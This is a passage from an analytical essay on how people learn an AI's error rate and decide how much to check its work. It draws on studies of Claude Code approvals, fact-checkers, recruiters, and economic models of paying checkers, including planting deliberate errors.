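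The result depends on the doctor failing to allow for the missing cases. With 20% of patients ill, 69% of the better machine's alarms are correct, compared with 37% of the worse machine's. A doctor who knew these two figures could tell the machines apart from the alarms alone. Real doctors also hear about some missed cases, when patients come back with symptoms. The model therefore describes someone who counts the cases they see without correcting for the ones they don't. This is probably common, but the model doesn't prove that learning from selected cases is impossible.

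In the model, a doctor can solve this problem by deciding which patients to biopsy without using the machine's recommendation, then comparing the recommendation with each result. The doctor always eventually learns whether the machine is better, but until then, patients don't benefit if it is.

### What unchecked answers can teach

People also get some evidence from answers they accept without checking, since they may notice a glaring error anyway. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) includes this in a simulation of people who read online answers written by humans or by AI. Each simulated user keeps a separate belief about each kind of source, such as AI-written medical answers, and updates it with counts like those above. A checked answer counts as one observation and an answer accepted unchecked counts as 0.3, so 57 checks that find no error count as much as 190 accepted answers with no visible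 problem.

Each check also uses part of a limited effort budget. With this budget, the simulated users checked 34.5% of the answers, compared with 70.2% without it. Their beliefs were closer to the truth (an error of 0.162 on the simulation's measure) than those of users who never updated (0.356). No people took part, and Zerhoudi chose how accurate each source was, so these figures illustrate the model but don't confirm it.

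Giving unchecked answers less weight delays a mistaken conclusion about the AI's reliability but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the AI gets 10% of briefs wrong, and an analyst who never checks notices 30% of those errors. The analyst's record will show a 3% error rate, however many briefs it covers, because unnoticed errors count as correct answers. Zerhoudi claims that beliefs end up close to the truth, but only after enough real checks.

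### When the AI changes

All these counts assume that the AI's error rate stays the same. But the company behind an AI may replace the model every few months, which makes the old record less useful for judging the new version.

A simple way to allow for this is to give old checks less weight. Suppose the analyst halves the weight of the whole record at each update. A record of 57 clean checks then counts as 28.5, the expected error rate goes back up to 3.3%, and the analyst needs 29 more clean checks to return it to 1/59. If only 20 briefs arrive between updates, the record can never count as more than 40 clean checks, even if the analyst checks every brief. The expected error rate then never falls below 2.4%, so checking remains worthwhile however good the AI is.

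Halving is only an example, and the right discount depends on how similar the versions are. If the analyst is as uncertain about a new version as they were about the first, they should repeat the trial. Frequent updates also reduce the value of a check, because its evidence applies to fewer briefs. In the example with the two kinds of AI, a check that isn't worthwhile for the current brief alone is worthwhile only if at least four more briefs will arrive before the next update.

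The analyst may not notice the update, or the work may change while the AI stays the same. Continued spot checks can reveal a rise in the error rate whatever its cause.

### What people conclude from successes and failures

People don't simply count right and wrong answers when they judge an AI's reliability. Dreyfuss and Raux asked participants to predict how ChatGPT would do on school mathematics questions, and also tested how one result changed those predictions. Participants first estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered a hard question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question, learned whether it was right, and made their estimate again.

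Correct answers raised people's estimates of ChatGPT's accuracy more when the question was hard for humans. According to the fitted results, a success on one of the hardest questions raised the estimate by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy question lowered it by about five points more than a failure on a hard one. Both reactions would make sense when judging a student, but they were mistakes with ChatGPT, because its accuracy hardly depended on how hard people found a question.

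More evidence may not correct this kind of mistake. In the experiment with 60 choices between a human and the AI, someone who gave every question to the AI stopped seeing how well humans did on the easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the mistaken beliefs to people assuming that what is hard for humans is also hard for an AI. In their theory, a person who fully holds this assumption never settles on using the AI only for the questions it answers better than humans, even after seeing many results.

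The parenting chatbot experiment shows how a bad first impression can keep people from using the chatbot and so from learning that most of its answers are good. People who saw the stranger mistakes lowered their estimate of the chatbot's performance by 80% more than those who saw more reasonable but equally useless answers. Afterwards, 1.3% of them used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the other group. Both rates are low, and the difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

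People may also learn less from an AI's record than from a person's. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) showed 900 people identical sequences of successful and failed predictions and attributed them to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher success rate raised people's expectations most when they thought the forecaster was human. This could be reasonable if they already had firmer views about what an AI can do than about what a human forecaster can do, since firm beliefs should change less.

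Using a tool at length doesn't guarantee an accurate view of it either. Qi and Wang cite an experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. The early-2025 tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards they still believed they had saved time. The developers were judging speed rather than errors, but the difficulty is similar. They did each task once, with or without AI, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

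### How users of a coding agent change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest set of figures on real use. It analysed how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users can instead let it act without asking, and can interrupt it while it works.

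| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

A turn is the work Claude Code does between starting and stopping, whether it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in how people supervise the agent. Newcomers approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less favourable, saying that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the figures, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but rose by only about four percentage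 points.

The rise in automatic approval looks like learning, because users who have approved hundreds of harmless actions have good reason to think the next one is harmless too. Anthropic describes a steady accumulation of trust, but acknowledges that some users may be changing a default setting to suit their preferences. Users may also have tired of clicking "approve", which would produce the same gradual rise whether or not the agent was reliable.

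Selection may also explain part of the rise. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, and people who had bad experiences may have quit before they counted as experienced.

The interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching closely. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Users who approve each step can also reject a bad action at the prompt, but users who have turned the prompts off can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise as more users turn the prompts off, even if people were catching fewer errors.

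Figures from Anthropic's own staff are somewhat better evidence that people learn how reliable an AI is. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the agent also improved, so staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct, without getting better at telling when it fails.

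If users were learning how reliable the AI was, their approvals should fall after a serious error, differ between kinds of task and drop for a while when a new model arrives. Anthropic doesn't report how individual users reacted to errors, but it does report that the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. The lack of a dip after new releases fits habit slightly better than careful learning, although the longest one in a thousand turns may not reflect what most users do.

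Learning, habit and selection probably all contribute to the overall pattern, but these data can't show how much each does. To separate them, researchers would need to ask users how often they think the agent makes mistakes, compare their answers with the true rate, and see whether users approve more often when they think it makes fewer mistakes.

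## Why people check less as AI gets more accurate

Even an analyst who knows the AI's exact error rate and never gets bored has a reason to check less as the AI improves. Checking a brief takes ten minutes however good the AI is, but the average time a check saves is the error rate times the 590 minutes gained by catching an error. That is 59 minutes when 10% of briefs are wrong, 11.8 minutes at 2% and 5.9 minutes at 1%. At 1%, the analyst would spend 1,000 minutes checking for every error found, to save 590.

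### When a better AI lets more errors through

Suppose the check finds every error and the AI's error rate is 2%. The analyst checks every brief, which takes 10.2 minutes on average including repairs, and no errors reach the colleague who uses the briefs. If the AI improves and its error rate falls to 1.5%, below the break-even rate of 1.7%, the analyst stops checking. The expected loss is then 9 minutes per brief, but the colleague now finds errors in about 15 of every thousand briefs.

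The analyst's decision is still correct if the colleague's time counts as much as the analyst's own. The analyst could have kept checking, at 10.15 minutes per brief, and stopped only because accepting takes less time overall. The same reasoning holds for any improvement in the AI. The old routine never takes longer with a better AI, and someone who knows the error rate changes the routine only when that saves time. Total time per brief therefore never rises, even when more errors escape.

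If a check catches only 70% of errors and raises no false alarms, the break-even error rate is 2.4%. When the AI's error rate is 2.5%, the analyst checks, and 7.5 errors per thousand briefs get through. Once the rate drops just below 2.4%, the analyst stops checking, and about 24 get through. The rate then has to fall to 0.75% before the colleague again finds only 7.5 errors per thousand.

In the search model, where the analyst chooses how long to look, escaped errors stay constant instead of jumping. The next table compares the two models, using a mean search time of five minutes for the search model.

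| AI's error rate | Fixed check: minutes spent | Escaped errors per 1,000 | Total cost (minutes) | Search: minutes spent | Escaped errors per 1,000 | Total cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0 | 10.5 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 14.4 |
| 2% | 10 | 0 | 10.2 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 1.5% | 0 | 15 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| 1% | 0 | 10 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 5 | 3.0 | 0 | 5 | 3.0 |

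As AI gets more accurate, checking can decline gradually or stop suddenly, depending on whether the analyst can shorten the check. Someone who reads through a report looking for oddities can stop a little earlier as the AI improves, but someone who has to rebuild a spreadsheet to test its total learns nothing until the end, so they must either do the whole check or skip it. Many workplace checks are all-or-nothing because a procedure lists the steps, and a small improvement in the AI can end them altogether.

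### Fact-checkers and a confident AI

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured how people's effort changes with the AI's confidence. In July 2024 they asked 1,501 Americans to each judge 30 statements from a Wikipedia-based database as true or false. Participants saw the probability that each statement was true according to GPT-4o, then a leading model, and could look things up online. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements rated 70% likely were true. They told participants this and tested that they understood it. Each correct judgement earned 35 cents, with a chance to win a further $20.

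People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely to be true. Part of that drop seems to occur because statements that are easy for GPT-4o are also somewhat easier for people, who would have spent less time on them even without the AI's rating.

In a second stage, about 2,000 new people saw the AI's probability for some randomly chosen statements and not for others, which gives a cleaner estimate. Seeing the probability reduced the average time from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds and the share of statements for which people used outside sources from 69% to 63%. They saved time mainly on statements where the AI was confident.

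| AI's probability that the statement is true | Change in time when people see it (seconds) | Change in the accuracy of people's own information (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 | −2.7 |
| 25% to 75% | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Above 75% | −7.0 | −0.3 |

The last column gives an estimate of how often people would be right if they used only what they had found out or already knew. It fell noticeably only for statements the AI judged false, and the average change over all statements was −0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The drop in checking was mostly on statements where checking would have taught people little.

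The cost-benefit account predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain as a lapse of attention because the same people, in the same session, slowed down for doubtful statements and sped up for safe ones. If anything, they cut back too little. Someone who trusts a calibrated AI has no reason to investigate a statement that the AI is certain about, yet people still spent about 60% as long on those statements as on the most doubtful ones. Some of that time went on reading the statement and entering an answer.

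Accuracy suffered because of how people weighed what they found, not because they checked too little. Participants in the first stage were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% if they had simply followed the AI. They got 62% of doubtful statements right, where the AI's answer was no better than a guess. But where the AI rated a statement below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. Agarwal and colleagues trace this mainly to people's overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves, and estimate that correcting it would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

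The researchers then used the results to predict what would happen with a better AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. They assumed that people would respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People see the AI's probability and decide | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides the clear cases, people the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
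| Share of statements best left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Having people judge every statement gives slightly better results than GPT-4o alone but worse results than GPT-5.6 Sol alone, because people would overrule the newer model too often. Leaving only the doubtful statements to people still helps with GPT-5.6 Sol, but by 0.3 points instead of the 2.4 with GPT-4o. These are predictions, and no one has tested them on people working with the newer model. Its measured accuracy of 86.4% is also probably too low, since the researchers examined 20 of its apparent errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

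### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The fact-checking experiment varied the AI's confidence from one statement to the next, while Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, gave different people AIs of different quality. He hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform and asked each to choose whom to interview from 44 job applications, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each applicant's actual math score. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20, depending on their accuracy.

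One group worked alone. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and they learned its accuracy beforehand. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback. The results cover the other 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. In the table, the figure for each AI group is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of that group's AI.

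| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Over 99% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks to open parts of the application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy allowing for stated confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 38% less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that their decisions were worse is much weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference on the ten-point scale, which gives more credit for confident correct answers, is borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

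Dell'Acqua calls the effect "falling asleep at the wheel," but the recruiter in his mathematical model relies on the AI by choice, not through inattention. The recruiter can follow the AI's signal or learn the truth about a candidate at a fixed cost, and investigates only when the chance of a mistake is larger than that cost. A more precise AI leaves fewer candidates in doubt, so the recruiter investigates fewer of them and accepts some wrong recommendations that investigation would have corrected. This is the same effect as the analyst's jump from 2% to 1.5%. The recruiter gains from the better AI even when the firm's decisions get worse.

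The data only partly fit this model. If recruiters had weighed costs and benefits, those with the near-perfect AI should have quickly accepted its recommendations. Instead, they took as long as recruiters with no AI and overruled it about 15% of the time, nearly always wrongly. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes a similar point about the AI that was 85% accurate. Its users were right 74% of the time but would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed every recommendation, so he argues that they intervened too much.

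The extra ten seconds did not help much either, since recruiters with the 75% AI were right about as often as the AI alone. The rates at which recruiters followed the AI are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. If recruiters with the 75% AI were right 75% of the time and agreed with it 53% of the time, they must have rejected about 95% of its wrong recommendations and nearly a third of its right ones. People who are right 72% of the time on their own are unlikely to spot errors that well. This arithmetic is rough because the figures are adjusted averages, but it is a reason not to rely on the reported rates of following the AI.

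Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as percentage. One had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The words may have had more effect than the numbers. He expects the result for accuracy not to replicate, but is more hopeful about the result for time.

Recruiters opened about the same number of sections in every group. Those with better AI may have opened them without thinking, or they may have read each one just long enough to confirm a recommendation they had reason to believe. To distinguish inattention from a sensible saving of effort, an experiment would have to raise the stakes while holding the AI's accuracy fixed, which neither experiment did. With higher stakes, people who were saving effort would slow down, but inattentive people might not.

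### When workers overrate a better AI

The argument that a better AI can't make things worse overall assumes that people know its error rate. When they overrate it, a more capable AI can lower total output, as Qi and Wang found. In their model, the worker has a fixed working day. Each project takes T minutes to set up, the AI then attempts it, and the worker reviews the result for V minutes. If the AI fails, the chance that the worker puts it right follows the same curve as in the search model. In the symbols used here, the number of successful projects in a 480-minute day is

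480 × (1 − q e^(−V/κ)) / (V + T).

The worker picks the V that gives the most successes, and stops reviewing altogether once the AI's error rate falls to κ/(κ + T).

Problems arise when the worker overestimates how quickly AI systems improve as they grow. If the worker thinks improvement is twice as fast as it is, they believe the error rate is the square of the true one, so they think an AI that fails half the time fails only a quarter of the time. The figures below use invented values of 20 minutes for T and five for κ.

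| AI's true error rate | Review time, accurate belief (minutes) | Successes per day | Review time, overrated AI (minutes) | Successes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no useful AI) | 9.7 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 13.8 |
| 70% | 7.6 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 14.4 |
| 50% | 5.6 | 15.7 | 1.4 | 13.9 |
| 45% | 5.0 | 16.0 | 0.1 | 13.3 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 17.5 | 0 | 16.8 |
| 20% | 0 | 19.2 | 0 | 19.2 |

A worker who judges the AI's accuracy correctly reviews less and completes more good projects as the AI improves. A worker who overrates the AI also gains at first, but when the error rate has fallen to 45%, this worker has almost stopped reviewing and completes fewer good projects than with no AI. Once the AI is good enough that nobody needs to review its work, overrating it does no harm. The drop in good projects comes at a high error rate because setting up a project takes only 20 minutes, which makes it tempting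 to start another instead of reviewing. With a setup time of 95 minutes, the low point comes at an error rate of about 22%.

In this model, the worker's belief gets further from the truth as the AI improves. In the search model, by contrast, a better AI never raises the total cost if the analyst's belief stays wrong by a constant factor. Qi and Wang assume that the gap grows and have no data showing that it does. Neither experiment above gives this assumption much support, because participants in both learned how accurate their AI was and then overruled it too often. People are more likely to overrate an AI where nobody measures its error rate. They may also be more likely to do so where employers reward AI use for its own sake. Qi and Wang cite press reports of firms that judge staff partly by how much they use AI tools.

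The model probably understates the damage in one respect. A failed project simply earns nothing, whereas a faulty brief can waste ten hours.

A firm that pays each time a worker uses the AI also has reason to want more review. Workers who ignore that expense start too many projects and review each one too briefly, even if they know the AI's true error rate. Slightly overestimating the error rate corrects this. If each use costs the firm 10% of what it earns from a successful project, workers who think the error rate is about 11% higher than it is will review for as long as the firm would like. Underestimating the error rate makes both problems worse. Where this reduces output, profit falls more steeply than output because the firm is paying for AI on a growing number of projects.

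### Errors too rare to notice

A better AI also changes what checking is like, because the checker sees almost nothing but correct work. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his co-authors reported that people who search images for a target miss a larger share of the targets when few images contain one, and later experiments replicated the effect. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on human review of AI output, Naito (2026) applies this finding to people checking AI. He says that when errors are rare, people both check less and miss a disproportionate share of the errors. The size of the effect may differ, since looking for a wrong figure in a brief is a different task from looking for an object in a picture.

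Part of this effect is sensible, because a good checker needs stronger evidence to reject an answer when errors are rarer. The checker in the earlier example should catch 87% of errors when 10% of briefs are wrong, but only 51% when 1% are. The errors that get past the checker then fall from 13 to 5 per thousand briefs, a much smaller improvement than the tenfold drop in the AI's errors. A falling catch rate is therefore a sign of carelessness only if the checker has become worse at telling faulty briefs from correct ones, or has started to require more evidence before rejecting a brief than the stakes justify.

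The harm comes from not noticing that people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Suppose a firm tests its ten-minute check on sample briefs, many of them faulty, and finds that analysts catch 90% of errors. At an error rate of 2%, that catch rate would save an average of 10.6 minutes per brief, slightly more than the check takes. But if analysts catch only 60% of errors once they are that rare, the check saves only 7.1 minutes. The firm then loses about three minutes per brief on average, and eight in a thousand briefs still go out wrong after passing a check it trusts. The firm could discover this by testing at a realistic error rate, but it would need a very large sample. Some organisations plant errors to make them less rare.

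### More work at a lower error rate

The number of uncaught errors depends on how much work the AI does as well as how often it is wrong. If an analyst sends out 1,000 unchecked briefs with a 1% error rate, ten are wrong. If a better AI halves the error rate but the firm orders three times as many briefs, 15 are wrong. Errors increase whenever the volume grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks.

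Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%. To keep the number of faulty papers from rising, their error rate would have to fall by 19% at the low end of that range and 47% at the high end. He also notes that the Japan Patent Office received about 2.7 times as many applications in December 2025 as in November, a surge that trade press linked to drafting with AI.

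More errors in total don't always mean a worse outcome. The extra 2,000 briefs in the example contain ten errors, which waste 6,000 minutes, or three minutes per brief. The extra briefs are worth having if each is worth more than that to someone. Naito argues that the absolute number of serious failures is what matters in fields such as patents, court filings and peer review. That standard is reasonable where a failure is irreversible or a fixed number of people have to deal with the consequences, but less reasonable where each piece of work has a benefit that can be weighed against its risks.

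Even when AI becomes more accurate, more errors can go uncaught if people have too much of its output to check. Suppose an analyst has 100 minutes a day for checking and receives ten briefs, 5% of which contain an error. The analyst checks them all and catches every error. Then the error rate halves to 2.5%, but 30 briefs arrive each day. Every brief is still worth checking, but the analyst has time for only ten, so the other 20 contain an average of one uncaught error every two days. The finished work is worse even though the briefs are more accurate and the analyst has neither over-trusted the AI nor stopped paying attention.

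Patent offices provide some evidence that reviewers check less when they have less time for each item. According to research that Naito cites, examiners search less and grant more patents after a promotion cuts their hours per application, and the patents they grant are less often valid. Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if volume keeps growing. In his model, if the work of reviewing grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers gives them 2.6 more years before they can't keep up. The model's growth rates are assumptions, and he presents its central limit on review capacity as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

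### Why checking need not decline

The predicted decline in checking assumes that only the error rate changes, but an AI that makes fewer mistakes may also do different work. A perfect check is worthwhile when q(c − R) is larger than k. When the error rate halves, checking is just as worthwhile as before if catching an error saves twice as much time or a check takes half as long. For an AI that gets 0.2% of briefs wrong, the analyst should still check if an error wastes more than about 84 hours, or if a check takes less than about 1.2 minutes.

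People give bigger tasks to better AI, but size alone doesn't make checking worthwhile. A ten-page report takes about ten times as long to check as a one-page brief. If an error spoils only the page it is on, the calculation for each page is the same as for the brief, and pages with an error rate of 0.2% are not worth checking. If an error anywhere spoils the whole report and wastes 6,000 minutes, the break-even error rate for each page falls to 0.17%, so the analyst should check all ten pages. Bigger tasks call for more checking when their parts depend on one another, as when a later calculation uses an earlier figure.

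People may also give a better AI harder work. The error rate on the tasks they hand over, which is the one that matters, can then stay the same even as the rate on any given task falls. The estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol would leave only 13.9% of statements to people can't reflect this because it keeps the task fixed.

Faster checks can completely reverse the jump in missed errors. When the AI's error rate fell from 2% to 1.5%, the analyst stopped checking and 15 briefs per thousand went out wrong. If each figure comes with a page reference and the check takes one minute instead of ten, the analyst should check every brief again. No errors escape, and the average loss per brief falls from 9 minutes to 1.15. Checking takes a tenth of the time it did when the error rate was 2%, but the analyst still checks every brief, so a drop in checking time doesn't by itself show that oversight has weakened.

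Higher stakes may not keep people checking when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.2%, a ten-minute check is worthwhile if an error wastes 6,000 minutes, because it saves 12 minutes on average. But the checker would find only about one error in 500 checks, which take about 83 hours. If the rarity of errors lowers the catch rate to 60%, the average saving falls to 7.2 minutes, less than the check takes.

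## Paying other people to check

A firm that bears the cost of errors that go uncaught may want more checking than the analyst would choose to do. It can't simply pay for ten minutes of checking, because an analyst who compares every figure with the accounts looks much the same as one who leaves the brief open on the screen for that long. The firm therefore has to pay for something it can observe, such as whether the brief turns out to be right.

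### Why a correct brief is weak evidence of effort

Yin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple model. The analyst chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which catches a share e of the AI's errors and costs the analyst e²/2 in some unit of pay. A brief goes out wrong only if the AI made an error and the analyst missed it, so it is correct with probability 1 − q(1 − e). If the firm pays r for each correct brief, the analyst's expected gain is

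r(1 − q(1 − e)) − e²/2.

A little more effort raises the analyst's expected pay at the rate rq and the cost of effort at the rate e. The analyst therefore increases effort until e = rq, so a firm that wants effort e has to pay r = e/q.

To get the analyst to catch half of the errors, the firm must pay 5 per correct brief when the AI's error rate is 10%, and 50 when it is 1%. In both cases, the effort costs the analyst the equivalent of 0.125 in pay. If full effort is the ten-minute check, one unit of pay is worth 20 minutes of the analyst's time. At a 1% error rate, the firm must therefore offer 1,000 minutes' pay per correct brief to get effort worth two and a half minutes' pay.

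The reward is so large because most of it goes to briefs that would have been correct anyway. With a 1% error rate, an analyst who checks nothing sends out 99% of briefs correct, and one who catches half of the errors sends out 99.5%. In the maze experiments, the bonus was 50 cents and the AI was wrong 20% of the time, so a perfect check would have earned an average of ten extra cents. If the AI had been wrong 2% of the time, a perfect check would have earned an average of one extra cent.

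### The human-AI contracting paradox

Wharton School professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox, which is also the title of their 2025 paper. According to a partly AI-written summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational firm may choose not to pay for vigilance even when people and AI together would produce the best outcome. It may instead limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

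The simple model produces all three responses for the brief. The results below assume that the firm loses 600 minutes when an error escapes and sets the reward that minimises its combined pay and losses. They leave out repairs.

| AI's error rate | Best reward per correct brief (minutes of pay) | Share of errors caught | Firm's cost per brief (minutes) | Firm's cost if it could see effort (minutes) |
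|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67 | 100% | 67 | 10 |
| 20% | 100 | 100% | 100 | 10 |
| 15% | 0 | 0% | 90 | 10 |
| 10% | 0 | 0% | 60 | 10 |
| 1% | 0 | 0% | 6 | 5 |

The firm should offer no reward once the AI's error rate is below one in six. At an error rate of 10%, a perfect check is clearly worth ten minutes, but to get one the firm would have to offer 200 minutes' pay per correct brief, while sending briefs unchecked loses an average of 60 minutes' pay per brief. As errors become rarer, a reward makes less sense because checking saves less and the reward has to be larger. In this model, paying is worthwhile only if an error costs more than (1 − q)/q² units, where q is the error rate. That is 90 units at a 10% error rate and 9,900 at 1%.

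The table also shows why a firm might choose a worse AI. An AI that gets 30% of briefs wrong costs this firm less than one that gets 15% wrong, because the analyst has a reason to check its work. An AI that gets 20% wrong costs more than the 90 minutes the analyst needs to write the brief by hand, so the firm should not adopt it if it can trust handwritten briefs without a bonus. The 30% AI would lose its advantage if the analyst had to rewrite each faulty draft from scratch, because it would then cost at least 94 minutes per brief.

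Economists had modelled similar trade-offs before. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who can give a decision to a person or an AI. The AI's choice is closer to what the employer wants, but the employer also needs the person to put effort into learning. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 model by Guan and colleagues in which the most accurate machine may not give the best joint results, because people respond to it strategically.

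There is less evidence that real firms face the paradox. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent less time on each application when their AI was better, but the evidence that they chose worse candidates was weak. The theory also assumes that people check only as much as their pay makes worthwhile, but many of the maze workers checked without a bonus. According to the Wharton summary, professional norms alone can't sustain attention when an AI rarely fails. That is plausible, but it is an assumption of the argument, not a tested result.

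Bastani and Cachon recommend making the AI's failures predictable. Suppose 1% of briefs are wrong and all the errors fall in a known tenth of the briefs, where the error rate is therefore 10%. The firm can then get effort of 0.5 on those briefs by paying 5 per correct brief instead of 50, and pay nothing on the rest. Its average expected pay falls from about 50 per brief to about 0.5.

In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon also recommends making inspection faster or easier. In the model, a check that takes a tenth of the effort needs a tenth of the reward, which exactly offsets the effect of a tenfold fall in the AI's error rate. He values people who can judge which tasks to leave to the AI, a skill he distinguishes from reviewing or fixing its output.

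### Why no accuracy bonus solves the problem

Yin and colleagues proved that the problem remains under more elaborate rules, such as paying for random spot checks, for a high overall score or for agreeing with other checkers. If pay depends only on which answers were correct, the expected pay needed to sustain any fixed level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

With a fixed reward per correct answer, pay grows in proportion to 1/q, as in the example. For more general payment rules, Yin and colleagues prove only that pay grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/q, assuming the checker cares just about average pay. That lower bound rises by the same amount with each tenfold fall in the error rate, whereas pay under the fixed reward rises tenfold.

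In the proof, a checker's effort improves accuracy in proportion to the error rate q. When q is small, effort improves accuracy only slightly, so pay must rise steeply with accuracy to make the effort worthwhile. A payment rule that works at every error rate must therefore get steeper and steeper as accuracy approaches 100%, and pay must rise without limit. Spot checks don't help because errors are just as rare in a random sample of answers.

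The general result applies only when one pay rule has to work at every error rate. A firm that knows the error rate can adapt the rule to it. In the simple model, suppose the AI gets 1% of briefs wrong, and the firm pays 82 units for each batch of 100 briefs if all of them are correct and nothing otherwise. The analyst's best choice is then an effort of 0.5 on every brief, which earns the reward 61% of the time. Expected pay falls from 50 units per brief to about 0.5.

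If the error rate falls to 0.1%, batches of 100 would require about 5 per brief, but batches of 1,000 would keep it at 0.5. But batches have serious drawbacks. A conscientious analyst would get nothing for 39% of them, and the reward for a batch of 100 is worth about 27 hours of pay. The firm also has to find out whether every brief in the batch was correct, which takes as much checking as it was trying to buy unless errors later become apparent on their own.

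Yin and colleagues also assume that pay can't be negative. If the firm could fine the analyst 50 units for each wrong brief, a flat payment of 0.375 per brief would cover both the effort and the expected fines. The firm's net cost would be 0.125 per brief, the same as the cost of the effort. But the fine would equal 1,000 minutes' pay, and an analyst who made the required effort would still incur it once in 200 briefs. Few employees would agree to that. The risk of losing a job or a professional licence may have a similar effect to a fine, which could explain some of the checking people do without a bonus.

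### Planting errors on purpose

Yin and colleagues' own remedy is to plant errors. The firm alters the AI's answer on a small, random share ρ of tasks and records the right answer. It pays a bonus b each time a checker corrects one of these errors. The checker doesn't know which tasks are planted, so expected pay rises with effort at the rate ρb, and the checker chooses

e = ρb.

In this formula, effort does not depend on the AI's error rate. If the firm plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays a bonus of 10, effort is 0.5 whether the AI gets 10% of its answers wrong or 0.1%. The expected bonus is 0.25 per task (5% × 0.5 × 10). For the brief, that is five minutes' pay instead of 1,000 at an error rate of 1%.

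Companies that pay people to label data already use "gold" questions, whose answers they know, to screen workers and decide on bonuses. Ordinary gold questions have the same weakness as spot checks, because an accurate AI gets nearly all of them right and a worker can pass by copying it. Planting an error in the AI's answer fixes this, because a worker who copies that answer always gets the question wrong.

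Planting errors makes checking affordable, but not always worthwhile. With a 10% error rate, the firm can get a full check of each brief for an expected bonus of 20 minutes' pay, well below the 60 minutes it loses by not checking. With a 1% error rate, the best bonus saves less than half a minute per brief, before counting the work of planting the errors.

Planting errors can take substantial work. If someone takes 20 minutes to plant a convincing error and record the correction, planting errors in 5% of briefs adds a minute to the average brief. Planting a tenth as many saves most of that time, but the bonus then has to be ten times as large to sustain the same effort. A checker who dislikes gambling may not work hard for a rare bonus of 100 units, worth 33 hours' pay. Before using the briefs, the firm must also remove any planted errors that the checkers missed.

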